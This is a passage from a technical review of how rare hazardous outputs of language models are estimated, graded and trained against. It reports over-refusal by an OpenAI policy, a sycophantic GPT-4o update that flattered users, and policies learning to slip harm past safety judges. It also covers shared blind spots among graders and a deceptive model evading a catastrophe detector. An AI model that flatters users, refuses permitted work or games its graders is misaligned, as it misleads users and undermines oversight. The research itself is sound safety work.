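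For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. Going from the first group to the second reduces $-\ln p$ by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, each further tenfold step reduces it by another third, to 6.1 and then to 4.1. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst of 1,000.

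Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst case. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This accuracy is useful for a quantity that varies so widely, but the forecasts depend on only ten prompts and assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, because adversaries may adapt and users may find new applications.

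Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for the rewritten requests to make forecasts for unseen prompts. They fitted on a random 30% of the rewrites and tested on the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But each request had 25 rewrites, so nearly every request must have had versions in both groups. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but not for new kinds of request.

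### The judge's own errors

Every one of these estimates needs some way to decide whether a response counts as an instance of the event. If a learned judge decides, its mistakes limit how small a probability anyone can measure. Let $f$ be the judge's false-alarm rate on harmless responses and $s$ the share of harmful responses that it catches. The rate at which it flags responses is

$$s\mu + f(1-\mu)$$

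Suppose that one response in a million is hazardous, and that the judge catches every hazardous response but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones. The judge then flags about 101 responses in a million, and only one of them is hazardous. Importance sampling does not help, because it estimates the rate of flags more efficiently but does not make the flags more accurate.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate would work if it were known precisely enough. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 100 million responses known to be harmless, far more than the 3 million needed for a good chance of finding a single hazard.

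A judge with the same false-alarm rate, one harmless answer in 10,000, has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. If it judged 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests, it would report a harmful answer for about 198 of them even if the model had never written one. That is almost exactly the share that Angell and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-7B.

Angell and colleagues' data suggest that the judge raised fewer false alarms than this. If its false-alarm rate was the same for all requests, that rate was at most about 1 in 51,000, which would be enough to produce all of Olmo's 17.9%. A higher rate would have flagged more requests than they found. The same rate would flag only about 18% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, not the 74% they found. Most of the Llama result is therefore probably real, unless Llama's harmless answers are much easier than Olmo's to mistake for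 harmful ones. The Olmo result is less certain, since false alarms could in principle explain all of it. They acknowledge that such judges are fallible but report no false-alarm rate.

The other studies mostly avoided learned judges by choosing events that are easier to recognise. For example, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long answers, and also measured extreme repetition in the 10 open models. Their method breaks a rare event into stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme 10% of cases and the next stage searches near those, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method needs only the model's answers, and as few as 200 can be enough.

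The prompts in that study were artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in actual use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. Length is such a score, but a score for dangerous advice would have to come from a learned grader, which would reintroduce the errors that counting tokens avoids.

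| Study | Event | Means of recognising it | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, sycophantic or invented answers | Language models as judges | The judges' error rates |
| Jones and colleagues | Dangerous information, misaligned choices | Fixed text, keywords, multiple-choice answers | Other wordings, open-ended behaviour |
| Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu | One chosen token | Exact match | Anything longer than a token |
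| Yang, Mittal and colleagues | Precisely defined properties of a text | The definition itself | Hazards without a precise definition |
| Eshra and colleagues | Very long or repetitive answers | Counts of tokens and repeated phrases | Harmful content |

Developers who use a proxy instead of a judge lose some accuracy. In most of their tests on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses the same instructions in a different order. In a smaller experiment, they searched whole answers for a keyword, which catches more wordings but can also flag an answer that mentions a substance only to warn against it.

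ARC's 2024 essay discusses this circularity and assumes a catastrophe detector, probably a weaker but trusted model that has extra time and can question the stronger one. Even a low chance of catching each catastrophe would be enough, because it would make a deceptive model's estimated rate higher than a benign model's. According to the essay, this could fail if the detector has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, or if false alarms are more common than the deceptive model's rare mistakes. ARC gave the detector low priority because it considered the estimation problem harder. The 2026 account still describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the programme.

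People can catch some of the judge's false alarms by reading the answers it flags. With 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, or 3.13 million in total, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave only about 313 false alarms to read. Missed hazards are harder to find because they are among the answers nobody reads. If one in every million unflagged answers is hazardous, people would have to read about 3 million of them to have a 95% chance of seeing one that the judge missed.

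## How graders score hazardous outputs they were seldom trained on

A grader can miss a hazardous output and score it as safe, or raise a false alarm and score a harmless output as hazardous. If developers use the grader only as a filter, each error affects a single output, but in training it also affects later outputs. A miss rewards the policy for a hazardous output and makes similar ones more likely. A false alarm trains the policy to avoid a kind of harmless output, and later samples may then contain too few examples of that kind for anyone to notice the mistake.

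*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case of the second error, an OpenAI policy that refused every safe request in the test set. Its reward model had learned from human comparisons that contained three times as many highly ranked refusals as low-ranked ones, so it scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding examples of refusals as bad answers to safe requests, which the original data had seldom covered.

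### Most flags on a rare hazard are false alarms

Suppose that one output in 100,000 is hazardous, and that a grader catches 90% of hazardous outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million outputs there are 100 hazards. The grader flags 90 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless outputs, so the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.00001}{0.9\times 0.00001 + 0.001\times 0.99999} \approx 0.009$$

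or about 0.9%. On a test set where half the outputs are hazardous, 99.9% of the same grader's flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right at the real rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000.

Such a grader is still useful to human reviewers, who would find one hazard in every 112 outputs it flags, instead of one in 100,000 without it. It is less useful as a source of reward, because it penalises 111 harmless outputs for each hazardous one. If the false alarms are scattered at random, they mostly add noise. If they fall on one kind of output, such as answers to chemistry homework, training will suppress that kind.

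### A safety judge's confident misses

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied the opposite error in Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed yes/no question with a probability. Here the question was whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm. To save money, developers can accept such a judge's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger model. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 93%, which sent 19.4% of responses to the stronger model, and let two open safety classifiers send on the same share. All three judged the same human-labelled responses, of which 267 were harmful.

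| Grader | Harmful responses confidently passed | Harmless responses confidently flagged | Misses shared with Jev | Shared misses expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 (11.2%) | 0 | | |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 29 (10.9%) | 4 | 15 | 3.3 |
| WildGuard | 33 (12.4%) | 1 | 16 | 3.7 |

Jev does very well on the usual measures, with an expected calibration error of 0.014 and nearly 98% of its confident verdicts right. It still let through a ninth of the harmful responses, because there were so few of them that a small number of wrong verdicts was enough to miss that share. Jev raised no false alarms among 1,342 harmless responses, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.2%, twice the rate in the base-rate example.

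Raising the threshold to 99% cut confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge. A newer version of Jev had 29 confident misses instead of 30.

The study measures these misses but does not establish their cause. Missing training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because WildGuard missed the largest share even though its developers had trained it on this test's companion training set.

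### What shared misses mean for combining graders

Letting an output through only if two graders both confidently pass it can reduce misses, but less so if the graders tend to miss the same responses. With Jev and Llama-Guard-3, 5.6% of harmful responses got past both. Adding the second grader halved the misses, but would have cut them about ninefold, to 1.2%, if the two graders' misses had been independent.

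Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same problem in a larger panel. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

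Safety teams can block an output if any grader objects, rather than follow the majority. This catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. Even that rule would have passed all 51 items. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel is therefore a poor measure of how large the problem is in safety grading, though the overlap between Jev and the two classifiers also suggests that graders share errors.

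Choosing better graders may not reduce the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors when scoring work against a rubric, even at high reasoning effort. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not distinguish between them. A second grader is most useful when its developers collected their examples differently, and the fact that another company made it is weak evidence that they did.

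### Training against the judge

Lee and colleagues then used Jev to train two small policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. In one variant, the reward was 1 if that probability was below 50% and 0 otherwise, and another variant replaced Jev with WildGuard. A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, which never affected the reward, marked which responses were harmful. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 in one Llama run for each type of reward.

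| Reward | Harmful responses | Harmful and confidently passed | Passed share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Jev's verdict, 1 or 0 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| WildGuard's probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 3% → 55% |

Harmful outputs that Jev passed became rarer in all 11 runs that used its probability, significantly in seven. They made up a growing share of the remaining harm in most of these runs, because training removed the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. This is a good result for the judge, although the rising share alone would suggest otherwise.

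With the 1-or-0 reward, passed harm increased significantly in both runs. This is probably because a response that Jev rates 40% likely to be harmful gets the same reward as one it rates 1% likely, so training doesn't push the policy towards the safer response. In 92% of the groups of eight responses that the algorithm compared, all eight got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them. A standard test of harmful requests would not have revealed the problem, because the policy's rate of harmful compliance on it still fell from 29% to about 16%.

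According to a second outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in the WildGuard run, even though that run looks safest in the table. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard rated few of them unsafe, so a developer who monitored training with it alone would have missed the increase.

Human labels showed that Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated how many harmful responses Jev missed. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from late in two of the runs that used Jev's probability. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13% were harmful by the final human label. Among all the responses Jev confidently passed, 10 were harmful by the final label. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the 10, but none of the 10 had been called harmful by both annotators.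 Stronger models may miss the same kinds of harm as Jev, or these responses may be borderline.

Harmful responses were also common in these runs, making up roughly one in ten responses to harmful prompts at the start. The argument that training hardly reaches errors on very improbable outputs therefore does not apply to these runs, so they do not test it.

### Searching for hazards instead of waiting for them

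Since ordinary samples contain so few hazards, developers can go looking for them. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out this idea as learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is a failure so bad that it must not happen even once. During training, developers have a judge that can decide whether any record of inputs and actions is catastrophic, including records that someone has made up. After release there is no time to consult it. Training repeats the following steps:

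1. Search for an input on which the current model acts catastrophically.
2. If the search finds one, add the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and retrain.
3. Stop when the search finds nothing.

Training a model on the inputs that make it fail would provably produce a model that never fails if the search for those inputs were exhaustive and the model could learn from the examples. An exhaustive search is impossible because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. In practice, people or a second model search for failures, which is a form of adversarial training. The data's coverage of hazards then depends on where the adversary looks rather than on how often the reference model fails. A failure that occurs once in a billion samples can appear thousands of times in the data, or never if the adversary does not look for it.

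The method also assumes that the judge can recognise a catastrophe. Christiano accepted that an unaided person could not do this for a powerful system, whose harmful actions might look inoffensive, and proposed using a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training. Shared misses do the most damage here, because a search cannot add a hazard to the data if the judge labels it safe. The method further assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe on every input. For this to hold, the judge has to assess the model's decisions and not only the outcomes, since some situations end badly whatever the model does.

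Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a small scale in 2022, at Christiano's suggestion. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, treated any physical injury to a story character as a catastrophe. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected sentences that introduced an injury. The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled passages. The researchers then added examples that had fooled earlier versions: 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3, and 4,904 that contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

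The researchers rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. This threshold blocked roughly a quarter of the harmless passages, yet readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many ways, so discarding good sentences did little harm. The same false-alarm rate would be intolerable where a user needs one particular answer.

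| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious test passages | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a new failure, without it | 20 | 44 |

Adversarial training made failures about twice as hard to find, but the project could not show that it made them rarer in ordinary use. The first classifier was already so reliable that the test could not detect an improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with true rates from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. Contractors could still break the final classifier in under half an hour, and researchers using other tactics found more blatant failures than the contractors did. This suggests the adversaries had found only some of the ways the classifier could fail.

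The task was also easier than detecting real hazards. Injuries appeared in 2.4% of the ordinary test passages, and most readers can recognise one. Ziegler and colleagues also used the classifier only as a filter, so no policy learned to evade it.

### Stating hazards as rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards avoid the need to sample each hazard by describing it. Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into simple yes/no statements about a response, such as whether it refuses, whether it is judgmental and whether it contains disallowed content. A language model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities was added to an ordinary reward model's score:

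$$R_{\mathrm{total}} = R_{\mathrm{reward\ model}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

To set the weights, the researchers had a model without safety training write four responses to each prompt. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed refusals and a response containing the forbidden content. Every such prompt therefore had a hazardous example, however rarely the reference model would have written one. People had to label only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

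| Training data | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules mainly reduced false alarms. Human comparisons, after the repair described earlier, still prevented more unsafe responses than the rules did. The rules also still need a competent grader. The largest model judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%, and even 94% is far below the accuracy needed for a hazard of 1 in 100,000. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a later OpenAI method that rewards safe and helpful output instead of focusing on refusal. The method maintained or improved safety in every harm category tested and made responses more helpful.

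Current models struggle to apply long written policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a policy with about 20 rules, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when rules modified one another and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. The measure is strict, because one error among 20 rules counts as failure. If errors on different rules were independent, 54.0% and 12.9% would correspond to about 97% and 90% accuracy per rule. The decline still matters, because written rules can substitute for examples only if models can apply unfamiliar definitions.

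### Hazard types left out of training

The most direct test is to remove one type of hazard from a grader's training data and see whether the grader still recognises it. Such tests are uncommon. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers usually train and test safety classifiers using the same list of hazards.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a test of a small classifier that flags unsafe user requests. The researchers picked four risk topics at random, deleted every training example about them, and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on all the examples. The scores are F1, which combines the share of unsafe requests caught with the share of flags that are correct.

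| Topic | In the training data | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Performance barely fell on three topics when they were left out of training. The classifier probably recognised them by features they share with the remaining hazards, such as an evident wish to hurt or deceive someone, which a request to reproduce a book lacks. Average performance on unseen hazards therefore depends on which ones the researchers leave out, and a hazard that looks harmless is the most likely to be missed. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found similarly uneven performance among existing classifiers, whose average F1 under Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. It attributes the gap to under-represented risks, but it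 does not test a version trained on more examples, so the gap could also arise because some risks are harder to classify.

A written description can replace some of the missing examples. In *PolicyMem*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a grader the text of a new set of safety policies but no labelled examples from it. The grader reached 92% of the detection performance of a version that was also trained on labelled examples. It was poor at identifying which policy a response had broken until it received about 50 examples for each policy. Its original training data came from other general safety collections, which probably contained many of the same hazards under different names, so the result is stronger evidence that the grader can apply new definitions than that it can recognise new hazards.

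Training on a narrow set of hazards can also make a grader worse at judging others. *SafeVision* (2025) tested image classifiers on eight categories absent from its own training data, including gambling and cults. It gave them a written policy and four examples in text. Two specialised safety models did much worse than general models such as GPT-4o. *SafeVision*'s own model did about as well as the general ones, apparently because its training included varied questions and answers about images. The agent graders described earlier similarly did worse on new benchmarks after training on the wrong ones.

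In all of these tests, the hazard was missing only from the last stage of training. The underlying models' earlier training had already included a great deal of text about violence, fraud and gambling, so the results may not carry over to dangers that few people have written about. *EnvTrap* (2026) comes a little closer to testing a new danger. GPT-5 generated physical hazards for robots without access to the training data of the safety model meant to prevent them. With that model in place, the pooled hazard rate across three robot control systems fell from 84.2% to 24.2%, but the test covered only two tasks.

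## Trials of methods that add coverage or make the grader cautious

Developers have tried two kinds of remedy for gaps in a reward model's data. One is to add coverage, by labelling new responses or describing what a good response contains. The other is to make the grader cautious, so that it gives lower scores to responses with little support in the data.

### Fresh samples, old labels

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared two ways of using a fixed set of comparisons. Offline methods such as DPO use only the labelled responses, whereas ordinary RLHF also trains the policy on fresh responses scored by a reward model. The second kind is called "online", although nobody labels the fresh responses.

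DPO and RLHF each provably lose at most an amount proportional to $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the root mean squared error on the reference model's responses and $C$ is the largest density ratio between a policy and the reference model. For DPO, this maximum is taken over every response and every policy, while for RLHF it includes only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

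A small example shows why DPO needs more coverage. The reference model writes two answers, both with a true reward of zero, and never writes a third. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as an answer's score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that makes both answers 9.5% less likely gives each a score of about −0.01, so its mean squared error is only about 0.0001. The missing 9.5% of probability goes to the third answer, and training can't correct this because that answer appears in no comparison. A real language model would give the third answer some probability, but if that were one in a million, the mean squared error would rise by only about 0.000001.

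In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples, so it penalises the policy for writing the third answer. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2/\beta$, because with a larger divergence it would do worse on the penalised objective than the reference model itself.

This limit is weak. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it is 20 nats, which allows a policy to always write a response that the reference model produces once in 485 million tries. Song and colleagues acknowledge the problem and assume that density ratios within the limit are reasonably small. They also conjecture that covering only the best policy is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

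The hybrid method HyPO trains on labelled comparisons, as DPO does, and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own unlabelled samples. It was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

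HyPO still won less often than ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model. In a second experiment, on a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. HyPO adds no labels, so it does not enlarge the covered region. It only penalizes the policy more for leaving that region, and at 49 nats the policy is still far outside it.

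Moving probability away from the labelled answers is sometimes correct, however. If one labelled answer has none of some good quality, the other has half of it, and an unlabelled answer has all of it, DPO can correctly make the unlabelled answer more likely and both labelled ones less likely. Song and colleagues show that this works when the answers share features. Without shared features, the same shift can just as easily favour a bad answer.

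### New labels for each new policy

The more direct remedy is to label the current policy's outputs. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the developers of Anthropic's early assistants and of Llama 2 did this roughly once a week, by giving crowdworkers access to the newest model and collecting comparisons of its answers.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, the share of pairs that annotators considered nearly equal rose sharply. The new labels cover the improved model's responses, but each one is harder to give and probably noisier.

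*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of updates at Meta, covering 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each version, Meta collected new conversations, had annotators compare possible replies, and retrained its reward models before training the next version. It also filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward models would not learn to score those instead of quality.

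Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Meta had no parallel series with old labels, so the tests don't show how much of the gain came from updating the labels. Engagement may also be a poor proxy for what is good for users, and new labels cannot correct that.

The main objection to relabelling is that it is slow and expensive. Its benefits also began to level off after three rounds in the gold-model experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi.

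### Answers borrowed from stronger models

Fresh samples from the policy have another weakness, which is that few of them are excellent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that these few matter most. They assume that the true rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's scores have the same spread but may put responses in the wrong order. If $t(u)$ is the true reward of a response that scores $u$, the KL-optimal policy earns a weighted average of these true rewards:

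$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,t(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Because the exponential gives most of the weight to high scores, about 63% of the policy's responses come from the top-scoring tenth when $\beta$ is 0.1, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. The formula gives the following results, all at a KL divergence of 1.3 nats.

| Reward model's mistake | Average true reward |
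|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Ranks the worst half in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Ranks the best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 |
| Ranks the best half in reverse order | 0.60 |

Errors at the top matter more than errors at the bottom. But the third row shows that confusing excellent answers with very good ones does little harm, because the policy still writes answers from the best tenth. The serious harm comes when mediocre or worthless answers get top scores, as in the earlier examples of rare classes.

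A developer can get excellent answers from a stronger model, but must then label responses that the policy would not write. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach by training reward models on pairs of answers to 5,000 medical prompts. The pairs came either from the base policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 labelled them. They then trained the policy against each reward model, and also against rubrics.

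Strong answers can also be used to refine a rubric. GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which items an answer met. GPT-4.1 then compared two top-scoring answers and added or changed items based on their differences. In one case, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined checklist required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. After this and other changes, the scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

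The table gives the trained policy's win rate against a stronger version of Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

| Source of reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Reward model, base policy's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, Gemini's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
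| Reward model, both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one pair of Gemini's answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The plain reward model was worse with borrowed answers than with the base policy's own answers. Adding the borrowed answers to the policy's own raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which suggests that the reward model had learned surface features that GPT-4.1 favored. A likely reason is that the differences between two Gemini answers are not the same kind as those between two answers from a weaker model, so the comparisons gave little information about the differences that mattered in training.

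Zhang and colleagues note that others have successfully trained plain reward models on up to 20 million comparisons of borrowed answers. The unrefined rubric did worse than the reward model trained on the policy's own answers, so the improvement came from refining the rubric.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which favours the rubrics, so the HealthBench gain is the better evidence. Even the best rubrics remained poor at comparing strong answers, the task that motivated them. On pairs of strong answers, the rubric refined on varied pairs agreed with GPT-4.1 only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3% for the unrefined rubric, with ties counted as errors. In longer runs, refinement delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

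### Searching for a reward model's own mistakes

Developers can also search for responses that a particular reward model gets wrong. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), Pathmanathan and Huang propose REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's scores to guide the search.

To find good responses that the reward model scores low, REFORM starts from a policy trained to write good responses. At each step it picks a token that lowers the score from among the policy's most probable next tokens, while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses that the reward model scores high, it starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. It keeps a response only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other response in the original pair. The search covers only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently.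 The developers then add the misranked responses, with the correct ranking, to the training data and retrain the reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang tried this on two datasets of safety preferences, with about 42,500 and 75,000 pairs. They tested the retrained reward models on answers with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspelled harmful words. Accuracy generally fell less than for ordinary reward models, except with capital letters. On unaltered answers, accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, these losses are too small to distinguish from chance.

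The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that the first policy writes good responses and the second writes bad ones. When this assumption is wrong, retraining teaches the reward model a new error. The search is also limited to tokens to which one of the two policies gives a high probability, so it can miss failures on text that neither policy is likely to produce. Pathmanathan and Huang accept that searching through text cannot find every failure, and they do not claim general robustness.

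### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came about and describes two separate failures.

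The GPT-4o update added a badly chosen reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This can happen even if neither grader makes an error. In a made-up example, the main grader takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the thumbs-up grader adds 2. Flattery lowers the score by 1 point if only the main grader counts, but raises it by $0.4\times 2 - 0.6\times 1 = 0.2$ points if the thumbs-up grader has 40% of the weight. More ratings would make the thumbs-up grader better at predicting what users like, but would not fix this. Lambert gives a similar interpretation in *Lecture 9*, and suspects that reinforcement learning always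 optimises whichever objective is easiest to increase.

The other failure was that no test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A sycophancy test might have stopped the release even with the same reward signals. OpenAI has said it will add sycophancy tests and treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

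The case is good evidence that a strong optimiser can exploit a reward signal in a released product, but weak evidence about coverage, because neither failure clearly involved a reward model misjudging responses outside its training data. That may have happened too, since the updated model's answers were more flattering than earlier ones, but OpenAI published no scores or error rates that would show whether it did.

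Nie and colleagues at Meta were more cautious with the same kind of data, finding users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. To help select training examples, they predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, but they kept annotators' comparisons as the main source of reward.

### Combining several reward models

When new labels are too expensive, a developer can train several reward models and treat disagreement among their scores as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance.

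Here is how the three rules would treat two answers scored by five reward models, with half the variance subtracted in the last column.

| | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 3.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.79 |

One reward model greatly overrates answer B. That is enough to make B win on the average, but A wins under both cautious rules.

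Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five small reward models. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did when labels were noisy. With clean labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%.

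Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The five reward models learned from identical data and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues examined how much variety these differences provide in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

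The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often and overrated each other's picks. An ensemble whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single reward model.

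Scores also need a correction before they can be combined, because comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point for each prompt. Two models in an ensemble can agree on every preference and still give scores ten points apart, which makes the lowest score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

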